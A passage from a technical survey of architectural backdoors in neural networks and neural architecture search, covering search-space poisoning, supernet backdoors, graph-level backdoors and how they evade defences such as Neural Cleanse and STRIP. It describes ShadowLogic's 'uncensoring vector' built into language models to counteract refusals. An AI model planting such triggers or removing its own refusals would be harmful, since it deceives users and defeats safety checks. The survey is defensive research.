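In the 2025 version of their paper, Coalson and colleagues measured this effect by running four existing search algorithms, chosen to represent different approaches, against four poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including one they designed specifically for NAS. Accuracy dropped only marginally, even when they poisoned a large share of the data. However, users run these searches to gain a few percentage points of accuracy, so even a small drop could remove a substantial part of that gain.

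An earlier experiment by the same researchers, on DARTS alone, shows the effect on the architecture in more detail. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the images, ran the search, discarded the weights and trained the resulting architecture from scratch on clean data. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from the architecture. Without poisoning, DARTS reached 97.20%, while random architectures averaged 96.88%. The researchers also ran an "anti-search", which looks for the worst architectures in the search space, and these still reached 93.46%. The search space itself therefore limits how much accuracy an attacker can destroy in this way. The results with poisoning, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

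| Poisoning during the search | 1% of images | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |
| Random noise in the images | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Attack designed for NAS | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |

The attack designed for NAS, which leaves the labels correct and changes each pixel only slightly, did no better than random noise. Wrong labels were more effective. With 5% of the labels wrong, the average accuracy of the architectures found fell below that of random architectures.

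The attacks also changed the architectures. The worst one found with wrong labels had one convolution and the rest skip connections, while the worst ones under the other two attacks kept three to five convolutions. The researchers suggest that DARTS chooses skip connections when labels contradict the images because these connections are less likely to add further error. Pang and colleagues found that removing skip connections made a DARTS network somewhat harder to attack, so wrong labels might also make the chosen architecture easier to attack. The DARTS experiment didn't test this, since it measured only accuracy.

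The researchers give two main reasons why their attack failed. They prepared the poisoned images on particular supernets, and the effect did not carry over well to the victim's. The attack also worked against the goal of the search. Even when 10% of the images are poisoned, the clean ones outnumber them nine to one, and they all push the search towards effective operations. The second reason would matter less to an attacker who wants an exploitable architecture, because such an architecture can be as accurate as its competitors. The experiments did not cover that case.

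Among the four algorithms in the published version, those that train networks during the search were the least robust, because they rely most on the data. Training-free algorithms were the most robust, but the architectures they produced performed about as well as random ones. Coalson and colleagues also found that a search can improve accuracy even when it uses unrelated data, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. This fits the small effect of poisoning, since a search that works with unrelated images is unlikely to depend much on a few altered ones.

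### Useless operations in the search space

An attacker who can edit the search space has a more direct influence. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (Wu, Saxena and Jain, 2021) demonstrates this with an attack on ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search), a supernet method in which a small controller network picks an operation for each layer and is rewarded for the accuracy of the resulting sub-network. The controller chooses among five operations: two convolutions, two kinds of pooling, and an identity operation that passes its input on unchanged. The attacker adds operations that contribute nothing useful, and does not need to know the task or the data.

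A single bad operation may do little, because the controller learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues therefore added many copies. With 300 copies of a bad operation next to five ordinary ones, a controller that has not yet learned anything picks the bad one about 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the original search space led to a test error of 25.33%. The copies raised it as follows:

| Added operation | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
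|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 27.28% | 40.87% | 55.29% | 69.19% |
| Dropout of 90% | 34.68% | 50.61% | 73.70% | 82.07% |

Dropout sets a random share of values to zero during training. A low dropout rate helps prevent overfitting, but a rate of 90% removes most of the information. Wu and colleagues also tried transposed convolutions, which roughly reverse ordinary ones. One pair slightly lowered the error, to 24.25%, while 50 pairs raised it to 65.41%.

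Anyone who looks at the list of operations will notice 300 extra entries. Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021), in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, reduced the number to two: dropout of 100% and a 3×3 convolution whose sampling points lie 50 pixels apart. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so at most one of the nine points falls inside the image. Adding these two operations raised the test error from 19.8% to 90.0%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

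Two bad entries are enough to affect most early candidates. The networks in this experiment have 12 layers, so if the controller initially picks evenly among seven operations, only (5/7)¹² ≈ 1.8% of candidates contain neither bad one. How often the bad operations appear does not fully explain the result, though. Saxena and colleagues reason that complete dropout erases all information and can produce invalid numbers, but six copies of it without the stretched convolution would appear in even more candidates, and they raised the error only to 37.60%. The paper does not explain why the combination is so much more harmful.

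The attacks in both papers lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. They use no trigger, and a user would notice an error rate of 90% and discard the network. Neither paper describes retraining the chosen architectures from scratch, so some of the error may come from the shared weights. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to weight sharing. Even without an attack, the error rates were 19.8% and 25.33%, far above the 3% to 4% that other searches reached on CIFAR-10.

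An attacker could instead add an operation to the search space that works well but contains a trigger detector. A perfect detector would not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so a search that rewards accuracy would not penalize the operation. Childress and colleagues list injected blocks among the threats to NAS and cite EVAS, but in EVAS the attacker ran the search and used an ordinary search space with no added blocks.

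The detector would also need access to the input image or to some other point with a known meaning, and the usual cell-based search spaces provide such access in few places. As of October 2026, no one appears to have tested the idea in a complete search.

### Search spaces written by a language model

The usual search space permits only a handful of operations, few enough for a person to read. But in the system of Jeong and colleagues, described earlier, a language model can write up to 160 code modules, eight for each of 20 places, which gives up to 8²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ combinations.

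Code that passes the system's automatic validity check can still contain a trigger detector. Participants in the user study by Langford and colleagues usually missed such detectors, and generated code may go unread.

A language model might write a detector because someone tampered with the model or because it copied code from a compromised source. The detector's position is less of an obstacle here than in a fixed cell, because the language model also designs the starting network and can connect a module to the input.

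Fine-tuning the language model on its own successful programs, as in *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs*, adds a further risk. A program with a perfect detector would train as well as the same program without it, so it could enter the fine-tuning data and make the model more likely to generate similar code later.

These risks follow from how the systems work, but there is no evidence that they have occurred. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor the work on layer widths studied a malicious language model, and no published demonstration appears to exist. Every candidate in the system of Jeong and colleagues consists of the starting network and the generated modules, so a reviewer needs to read the code of only one network and at most 160 modules, however many combinations the search could form. A backdoor whose parts sit in several modules would still be hard to recognise.

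### The objective

The objective determines which candidate the search selects, so an attacker who changes it can steer the search without adding any operation. Childress and colleagues list this as reward tampering and again cite EVAS. But the EVAS attacker runs a private search, so no victim used a corrupted objective.

The modified DARTS of Bober-Irizar and colleagues is closer to reward tampering, but it did not produce a usable backdoor. Reward tampering therefore remains a proposed attack, and this experiment, the most relevant one, is evidence against the version with a fixed trigger.

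Tampering that favours a searched-for weakness looks more feasible, because EVAS is an ordinary program that can run on anyone's computer. A victim would probably notice a search that never measures accuracy, so the attacker would have to make the search favour both accuracy and exploitability. The change could be small. Among the 32 cells that Pang and colleagues measured, a hidden bonus worth slightly more than 0.41 percentage points of accuracy would rank the most exploitable cell above the most accurate one, and the victim would still see accuracy close to the best.

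Such a small loss would be hard to distinguish from chance variation between training runs, so a victim who repeated the search honestly and got a different architecture would have no proof of tampering. The scoring code would be better evidence, since any added term must appear in that code or in something it loads.

### Backdoors in selected parts of a supernet

DARTS discards its supernet's weights after the search, but some developers keep the whole supernet so that a device can switch between sub-networks at runtime. A self-driving car, for example, might use a large, accurate sub-network when it drives slowly through a storm and a smaller, faster one in clear weather. Training such a supernet often takes more than 1,000 GPU hours, so organisations share pretrained ones.

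*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor that is active only in sub-networks the attacker chooses. In the car example, it might work only during storms. The attacker has to influence the training, perhaps as the supplier of a pretrained supernet, as an insider or through malware on the training servers. The attacker must also know the supernet's architecture and how the device selects a sub-network.

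Ordinary poisoning cannot confine a backdoor to one sub-network, because sub-networks share weights. Oygenblik and colleagues trained a supernet on German traffic signs to about 96% accuracy, then added a black square to 10% of the training images and trained for another ten epochs. Nearly every sub-network they sampled responded to the trigger, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them. When they fine-tuned only the target sub-network on the poisoned data, the attack still succeeded more than half the time on many others.

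VillainNet adds an opposing goal for the other sub-networks. At each step, training lowers a sum of two errors:

p · (target sub-network's error in assigning triggered images to the attacker's class) + δ · (another sub-network's error in assigning images to their correct class)

Here p sets the balance between the two goals, and δ is the distance between the two sub-networks, from 0 to 1. The more a sub-network differs from the target, the more strongly training pushes it towards correct answers. Similar sub-networks may keep some of the backdoor, which helps the attacker because a device choosing among 10¹⁹ sub-networks would almost never select the exact target.

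Oygenblik and colleagues calculate δ from the amount of computation, the widths and depths of the layers, or the weights two sub-networks share. The choice changes which sub-networks count as similar. Two of the paper's example sub-networks need almost the same computation, 181.91 and 181.67 million operations, but their structures differ by about 40% of the maximum. An attacker can affect both by using the measure based on computation, or affect one and leave the other largely untouched by using the measure based on structure.

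The researchers tested two supernets, one derived from MobileNetV3 and one from ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time in the chosen sub-networks, a rate comparable to that of ordinary poisoning. In the traffic-sign example, the other sampled sub-networks responded to the trigger at close to the rate of random guessing, and clean accuracy remained comparable to the original 96%.

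### How many sub-networks a defender must test

Testing all 10¹⁹ sub-networks is impossible, so a defender has to sample them. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, finding the backdoor takes 66 sub-networks on average, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. The defender must run a backdoor test on each one, so the amount of testing rises by the same factor.

The upper figure follows from a measure called granularity, φ, the share of sampled sub-networks in which the backdoor is detectable. With random sampling, a defender needs 1/φ tests on average to detect the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning had a φ of 0.994, so the first test nearly always succeeds. The lowest φ for VillainNet was 0.004, which gives 1/0.004 = 250 tests. An average of 66 tests corresponds to a φ of about 0.015.

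If φ is 1/66, a defender who stops after 66 random tests, the average number needed to find the backdoor, has a (65/66)⁶⁶ ≈ 37% chance of missing it. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 197 tests, or 748 if φ is 0.004.

These numbers depend on how Oygenblik and colleagues define "detectable". They count a sub-network as detectable if its attack success rate is more than two standard deviations above the average for an unpoisoned supernet. The standard deviation comes from the sampled sub-networks, so widely varying success rates raise the threshold. If the rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard deviation would be about 29 percentage points, and a sub-network with a success rate of 50% would not count. A defender with a fixed threshold might need fewer tests. But the researchers measured success with the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender would have to find.

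The defender also needs fewer tests if they know which sub-networks the device will select. The attacker needs this information to choose a useful target, and the device's owner has it too. If the selection rule allows only a dozen configurations, testing those dozen covers every case that can occur in use.

VillainNet's backdoor is in the shared weights, not the architecture. Whether it is active depends on which sub-network is chosen, but the structure contains no trigger detector. Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor, so it would not affect someone who uses a supernet only to choose an architecture and then trains that architecture anew, as with DARTS. But retraining would take the 1,000 GPU hours that someone might download a supernet to avoid. Searches that keep the parent model's weights, such as NVIDIA's Puzzle, also pass on whatever that model learned, although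 Oygenblik and colleagues did not test such a case.

### Export and compilation

After training, a converter usually translates the model into a standard graph format such as ONNX, and a compiler may then translate the graph into instructions for a particular chip. Both programs normally rewrite the architecture by merging operations, replacing some with faster equivalents and removing others. A malicious converter or compiler could also add a trigger detector, and the architecture file that the search produced would remain clean.

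Researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a finished model in this way. Langford and colleagues inserted detectors into a trained ResNet18 without changing its weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) presents a method for language models and targets Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The method converts the model to an ONNX graph and compares the model's internal outputs on 100 harmless prompts with those on 100 harmful prompts that the model refuses. It uses this comparison to calculate an "uncensoring vector", a set of numbers meant to counteract refusals, and then builds the backdoor into the graph.

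Neither method involves an architecture search, but both show what an attacker can do with access to the exported graph. A compromised converter in an AutoML pipeline would have that access for every model it handles.

Retraining has a different effect here than in the earlier cases. If the victim discards the weights, trains again and exports with the same converter, the converter can add the detector again. But the uncensoring vector in *ShadowLogic* comes from the internal outputs of one trained model. A model trained from a new random start would represent the same prompts differently, so the old vector would probably fail and the attacker would have to calculate a new one. A detector that reads the input directly and acts on the final output does not have this limitation.

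## Why inspecting weights and training data misses the flaw

Most backdoor defences are older than architectural backdoors. Pang and colleagues count it among the strengths of EVAS that it evades defences based on parameters or training data. The argument has three steps:

1. These defences look for traces that an attack left in the data or the weights.
2. An architectural backdoor needs no such traces, because the victim can train on clean data from a random start.
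3. The defences therefore miss it.

The conclusion holds only for defences that inspect just the weights or training data. Many well-known defences run the finished model and examine its answers. Those answers depend on the architecture as well as the weights, so these defences could in principle expose an architectural backdoor.

| Defence | What it examines | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training examples | The attacker put altered examples in the training data |
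| Neural Cleanse | The model's answers to altered inputs | One small pattern moves most images into the attacker's class |
| STRIP | The model's answers to mixtures of inputs | The trigger still works when another image is mixed in |
| Fine-Pruning | The activity of neurons on clean data | The backdoor uses neurons that clean data rarely activate |
| Classifiers trained on other models | The model's answers to selected queries | The training examples include similar backdoors with correct labels |

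### Filtering the training data

Two common filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use a trained network's internal values for each training example. Poisoned examples share a trigger that the rest of their class lacks, so their values tend to form a separate group or to stand out in one direction. The defender removes these examples and retrains the network.

A perfect filter would return the EVAS victim's training data unchanged because they contain nothing to remove. Childress and colleagues add that an architectural backdoor can stay dormant on clean data and therefore produce no unusual activations. The one exception is the EVAS variant in which the attacker adds a few triggered images to the fine-tuning data. A filter might detect these images, but Pang and colleagues did not test one.

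### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that moves images from other classes into it. For a class t, it looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

average over x of ℓ(f(x⊙(1−m) + p⊙m), t) + c·|m|

Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels changed, and c sets how much the mask's size counts. The same m and p must work for all images x.

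The search gives one mask size per class, and the target class of a backdoor should have an unusually small mask. The method scores each class by dividing its distance from the median mask size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. It treats a score above 2 as a sign of infection. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels and the median distance is 10. A class with a 15-pixel mask scores 45/14.8 ≈ 3.0 and is flagged, while one with a 45-pixel mask scores about 1.0 and is not.

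Neural Cleanse gave the EVAS target class an anomaly index of 0.895 on CIFAR-10, 0.618 on CIFAR-100 and 0.674 on ImageNet16, all well below its detection threshold of 2. Pang and colleagues attribute this to Neural Cleanse's assumption that a single trigger works on every input. EVAS triggers are specific to each input, so there may be no single small pattern for Neural Cleanse to find.

By contrast, the trigger for a built-in detector can fit the assumption well. The checkerboard of Bober-Irizar and colleagues works on every image and covers nine pixels. The search could still fail because it uses gradient descent, which depends on small improvements. A detector made of logic gates gives the same output for nearly every wrong pattern, so the gradient for those patterns is zero and can't guide the search.

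A defender could instead try patterns one by one. A 3×3 pattern of black and white pixels has 2⁹ = 512 variants, but an 8×8 pattern has 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹, too many to try. Childress and colleagues recommend a more selective method, DeBackdoor, which searches through families of possible triggers using only the model's outputs. They consider it suitable for some architectural backdoors but cite no test on one. It would also have difficulty finding a trigger if the detector does not respond to patterns that nearly match it.

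### Screening inputs

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It mixes each incoming image with clean images and measures the entropy of the model's answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. A universal trigger should still dominate the mixture, so the model remains confident and the entropy stays low. With ten classes, a model that gives one class 99.1% and the others 0.1% each has an entropy of about 0.07. If a mixture of two ordinary images splits the probability evenly between two classes, the entropy is 0.69.

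Pang and colleagues measured how well STRIP separates triggered from clean images using AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. STRIP scored 0.49 on CIFAR-10, 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and 0.49 on ImageNet16. Each EVAS trigger is made for one image and has little effect on others, so it does not dominate when STRIP mixes that image with others.

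A built-in detector might evade STRIP even with a universal trigger, because STRIP blends the input with other images, which changes the pixel values. In an equal blend of the checkerboard and plain mid-grey, white pixels fall from 1 to 0.5 and black pixels rise from −1 to −0.5. By the formula given earlier, the detector's response drops from about 12,400 to about 0.00004, and the network classifies the blend as it would without a backdoor.

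Langford and colleagues' untargeted backdoor, which sets every class score to zero, would also be a problem for STRIP, which looks for low entropy. Equal scores give equal probabilities and therefore the highest possible entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten classes. Both points follow from the published formulas but still need experimental confirmation.

### Pruning

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. It deletes neurons that clean data rarely activate, since a learned backdoor often uses such spare capacity, and then fine-tunes the network. Pang and colleagues applied it to the EVAS cell and to ResNet18:

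| Dataset | Architecture | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EVAS cell | 81.51% | 72.56% | 94.26% | 90.53% |
| | ResNet18 | 59.73% | 50.95% | 96.10% | 94.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | EVAS cell | 60.97% | 54.55% | 71.54% | 64.92% |
| | ResNet18 | 53.53% | 38.54% | 78.10% | 73.35% |
| ImageNet16 | EVAS cell | 55.83% | 32.57% | 45.92% | 40.28% |
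| | ResNet18 | 42.28% | 27.59% | 47.62% | 42.53% |

On ImageNet16, the defence removed about two-fifths of the attack's success on the EVAS cell and reduced the cell's lead over ResNet18 from 13.6 to 5.0 percentage points. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

The results only partly support the claim by Pang and colleagues that Fine-Pruning affects the EVAS cell less than ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, the cell's success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points and ResNet18's by 15.0. On CIFAR-10 the drops were almost equal (9.0 and 8.8), and on ImageNet16 the cell's drop was larger (23.3 against 14.7). Relative to the original success rates, the cell lost less on both CIFAR datasets but still more on ImageNet16.

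Pruning may have contributed little on the CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning alone lowered attack success on the EVAS cell to 74.40% on CIFAR-10 and 53.50% on CIFAR-100, close to the results with pruning. There is no result for fine-tuning alone on ImageNet16, so it is unclear which step caused the large drop there.

Pang and colleagues suggest that different triggers activate different neurons and that the weakness spreads across the whole structure. Either could explain why pruning has a limited effect, but they don't report any measurements of neuron activity that would test this.

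Fine-Pruning removes neurons, so its effect on a built-in detector depends on whether the detector has neurons to remove. A detector made of weightless operations may have none. Childress and colleagues write that pruning can disable simple single-path backdoors, but also that it is poorly suited to architectural backdoors. Both statements can be true, since only some backdoors send their signal through removable neurons.

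### Classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models

Another approach, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), treats detection as a learning problem. The defender collects many models, labels each one as clean or backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs on a set of queries. The classifier then labels an unfamiliar model by its outputs on the same queries.

Childress and colleagues point out that such classifiers depend heavily on what their training examples cover. If the only backdoors in those examples come from poisoned data, the classifier may not recognise a logic-gate detector or a weakness found by search.

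The labels can also be wrong. A defender may train the example models with the suspect's own architecture to rule out irrelevant differences. If that architecture is flawed, the examples labelled "clean" have the flaw too, and the classifier learns to treat it as normal.

Existing benchmarks are little help in measuring these problems because, according to Childress and colleagues, they mostly cover backdoors in data and weights. Their account of TrojAI, a series of detection challenges sponsored by the US government, is inconsistent. They say its fifteenth round, in 2024, moved to structural backdoors, but also that the challenges have not extensively tested hidden architectural ones.

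### The experiment that would separate location from trigger type

Neural Cleanse and STRIP test the behaviour of the whole model, so the three-step argument does not explain why they fail against EVAS. EVAS differs from a standard backdoor in that its weakness is in the architecture and its triggers are input-specific. Either difference could cause the failure.

Pang and colleagues ran half of the necessary control in an appendix. They trained trigger generators against other architectures on CIFAR-10 and applied the same two defences:

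| Architecture | Neural Cleanse score (alarm above 2) | STRIP score (0.5 means guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| EVAS cell | 0.895 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 1.110 | 0.49 |
| Random cell I | 1.133 | 0.52 |
| Random cell II | 1.505 | 0.51 |

Both defences miss the attack on all four architectures, and Pang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the input-specific triggers. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that moving a flaw from the weights into the architecture hides it from these two defences. Neural Cleanse arguably should not have flagged the other three networks anyway, since they had ordinary architectures and clean training data.

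Both defences still need to be tested on a fixed trigger built into an architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues have already built suitable models. A researcher could retrain the targeted version of their checkerboard network from scratch on clean data and run both defences on it. For comparison, the researcher would train the original network with BadNets, using the same checkerboard and target class, and a third copy without any attack.

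If the defences flagged both backdoors, their location would make little difference to detection. If they flagged only BadNets, the architectural design would be contributing to the evasion. The researcher would then need to find out why, for example by computing the Neural Cleanse objective for the true checkerboard trigger. If the checkerboard gave a lower value than the pattern the search had found, the assumption of a small universal trigger would be correct and the search would have failed.

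### No clean reference model

A defender who has the training data can check for a backdoor in the weights by training a clean copy of the same architecture and comparing the two models. This check fails when the flaw is in the architecture, because every honestly trained copy has the same flaw. In the extreme case, Langford and colleagues' networks with and without a detector had identical weights, so comparing the weights can't reveal the detector.

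Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's model from one produced by a specified honest training procedure. If that procedure uses the flawed architecture, both models come from the same process, so the flaw is undetectable even though the attacker used no cryptography. If the procedure uses another architecture, the models are easy to tell apart, but the difference does not show whether the attacker's architecture is worse.

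Neural Cleanse needs no second model because it compares the classes within one model. This works if the attacker has weakened one class. The EVAS proxy score does not refer to a target class, so the search may well find architectures in which every class is easy to reach. If reaching each of the ten classes took changes to 15 pixels instead of 60, every class would be at the median and none would stand out.

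The defender therefore needs to compare the suspect architecture with several others. This means training them all on the same data, attacking each in the same way, and comparing the success rates. If the suspect is a modified version of a published network, the original is the natural reference. A newly searched cell has no original, but the defender can use close variants, such as cells that differ by one convolution and have similar accuracy. Each architecture needs several training runs.

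### A detector for triggered inputs

A defender can also compare how the same model processes different inputs, as STRIP does, but use the network's internal values instead of its outputs. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested such a detector on architectural backdoors they built by hand. Their models process images and text together, and the trigger is a word or character in the text.

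The backdoor adds a fixed vector s to the network's internal values φ at one layer:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s·T(x)

T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The layer is unchanged on clean inputs. A triggered input shifts the internal values towards the attacker's goal, such as refusing to answer.

The detector measures how similar the internal values are from each layer to the next. It learns the normal range of these similarities from clean inputs alone and flags inputs outside it, with these results:

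| Model and task | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, image retrieval | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, answering questions about images | 100% (500 of 500) | 2.6% |

The false alarms would be a practical problem if attacks were rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests contain the trigger. On BLIP, the detector would flag 924 of these and about 99,200 clean requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. On Qwen3-VL, about one alarm in 27 would be genuine.

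An alarm can still help an investigator find the trigger. Briglia and colleagues identified the part of the text that contributed most to each alarm, and it was the trigger in 94.0% of cases on BLIP and 99.8% on Qwen3-VL. They note that an alarm alone does not prove that the model has an architectural backdoor.

The method cannot rule out a backdoor in a model before anyone uses the trigger. Briglia and colleagues also expect that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers. The experiments cover users who adopt a trained model and do not include retraining from scratch.

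The results may not extend to EVAS either. In this backdoor, the trigger switches on an operation that is inactive on clean inputs. But in the EVAS cell, clean and triggered images pass through the same ordinary convolutions, so a triggered image might not stand out in the same way.

### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in a model's weights are undetectable. They distinguish a black-box defender, who can only query the model, from a white-box defender, who has its full description.

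Their digital-signature backdoor can be added to any classifier. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient black-box test can distinguish the altered classifier from the original, and even a defender with the full description cannot efficiently find an input on which the two differ. But the construction does not hide the signature check, so a white-box defender may recognise it.

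A signature check built from fixed operations would be a built-in trigger detector, and so an architectural backdoor. No efficient search over inputs could find its trigger, so the defender would have to find the check in the computation graph.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for a narrower group of models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

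The vectors gᵢ are meant to be random and stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker instead picks vectors that look random but have a hidden relation to a secret key k. In simplified form, adding k to the input shifts each gᵢ·x by half a unit. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's output.

Distinguishing these vectors from truly random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. Training an ordinary deep network also adjusts its hidden layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can be made to survive such training.

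The proof also shows that a supplier could demonstrate that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still plant this backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. A guarantee of honest training is even less useful against an architectural backdoor, because honest training leaves the flaw in place.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor. It runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. The robustness guarantee does not depend on the model's internal structure, so it applies to architectural backdoors too. However, it covers only input changes much smaller than the noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. The EVAS objective sets no limit on trigger size, so the guarantee may not cover EVAS triggers.

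A later reply shows that poisoned training data cannot provide the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples that the rule has labelled as triggered or not, and the model learns to respond to triggered inputs.
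2. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

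The result does not guarantee that a defender can detect a poisoned model. The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its rule as separate problems. The proof also requires that the architecture not depend on the secret rule, so it does not cover attackers who build a trigger detector into the architecture.

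## Inspecting the architecture itself

A built-in trigger detector leaves no trace in the training data or the weights, but its operations must appear in the computation graph, so a reviewer could find it by reading the graph. Experiments with human reviewers suggest that this is harder than it sounds, and automated checks do better only on narrowly defined questions.

### The user study

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. They inserted backdoors designed to be hard to notice into six published image networks. Participants read the networks' Python definitions in PyCharm, a code editor with syntax highlighting, and discussed them with an interviewer.

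In the first part, participants did not know about the backdoors. Each saw five pairs of networks, had one minute per network, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and warned that some networks might contain one. Participants then had two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious.

| Backdoored network | Clean alternative in part one | Chose the backdoored network | Found the backdoor in part two |
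|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet | 3 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| ConvNeXt | RegNet | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| GoogLeNet | VGG | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| MobileNetV2 | MNASNet | 0 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Swin Transformer | MaxViT | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| All | | 12 of 36 (33%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

(The paper prints a total of 10 for the last column and elsewhere gives "10 out of 55 cases", where the 55 include 25 reviews of clean networks. The rows add up to 11 of 30, which matches the reported 37%.)

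The 33% is weak evidence about backdoors, because each pair contained two different networks, never the same network with and without a backdoor. Preferences could be just as strong when neither network had a backdoor. In one such pair, participants chose ViT over MobileNetV3 all ten times. They mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and familiarity. One preferred a network because it did not use a particular, ordinary activation function. Participants rarely mentioned the backdoors and dismissed them when they did, which is more informative than the 33%.

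The 37% is an average of very different results across networks. Reviewers found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt or EfficientNetV2, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four networks. Seven of eight reviewers missed the GoogLeNet backdoor, which reads only the network's final class values. The Swin Transformer code replaced the variable name x in some places with identical-looking Cyrillic and Coptic letters. PyCharm displayed a warning about unusual characters, but only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor.

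Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean networks. They most often suspected standard code that downloads pretrained weights from a third party, followed by code that rescales images with hard-coded numbers. Both were harmless here, although attackers could exploit such code in other ways.

Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal because the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Two minutes is also short for reviewing a definition of hundreds or thousands of lines, and an experienced reviewer with a day might do much better. The participants, who were mostly students, noticed the backdoor in 37% of reviews. Childress and colleagues, however, cite the study as showing that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed it.

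### Language models as reviewers

Langford and colleagues gave the same six networks, plus a clean ResNet and a clean ViT, to two free chatbots on 21 January 2024: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard. They tried three prompts. The table shows how many of the six backdoors each model identified, with answers that would only have helped an expert find the backdoor in brackets:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
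|---|---|---|
| Is there anything suspicious? | 0 (2) | 3 (3) |
| Can you identify a backdoor? | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| The same as the first, after a definition and an example of a detector | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |

Bard identified the backdoor in 8 of 18 attempts (44%). With at least one prompt, it found the backdoor in five of the six networks, missing only the one in the Swin Transformer. GPT-3.5 was nearly useless. The paper's general claim that language models outperform humans at this task therefore depends only on Bard's results for six networks.

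The wording of the prompt affected false alarms more than detection. Bard named 23 harmless components across the eight networks when asked for anything suspicious and 9 when asked for a backdoor, but it found the same number of backdoors with either prompt. Including an example detector in the prompt did not help, and Bard twice refused to answer that prompt.

Much more capable models have since replaced both chatbots, so these scores are a poor guide to what a language model could find in 2026. A new test would need new backdoors, because Langford and colleagues published the six networks and later models may have been trained on them. It should also include each network without its backdoor, to show whether the model responds to the backdoor or to the network's general style.

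Even if a much better language model found no backdoor, its judgment would not prove that the architecture is clean.

### Tracing fixed operations from the input and output

Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that the requirements of their attack also make it detectable. Langford and colleagues propose a check based on a more general condition, that a backdoor's trigger detector needs a semantically meaningful representation to work on. A typical network has such representations only near the input, near the output and behind any frozen pretrained network. A reviewer can follow the data from there and confirm that nothing unexpected happens to it before it reaches the trainable layers.

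A program can do much of this inspection. It starts at the input and follows every edge of the graph, stopping at each operation that has weights. Training cannot change how the operations it passes process the input. The program then repeats the trace backwards from the output. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

Take the small network from earlier with a detector d added:

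y = (max(0, w·x + b) + x) · (1 − d(x))

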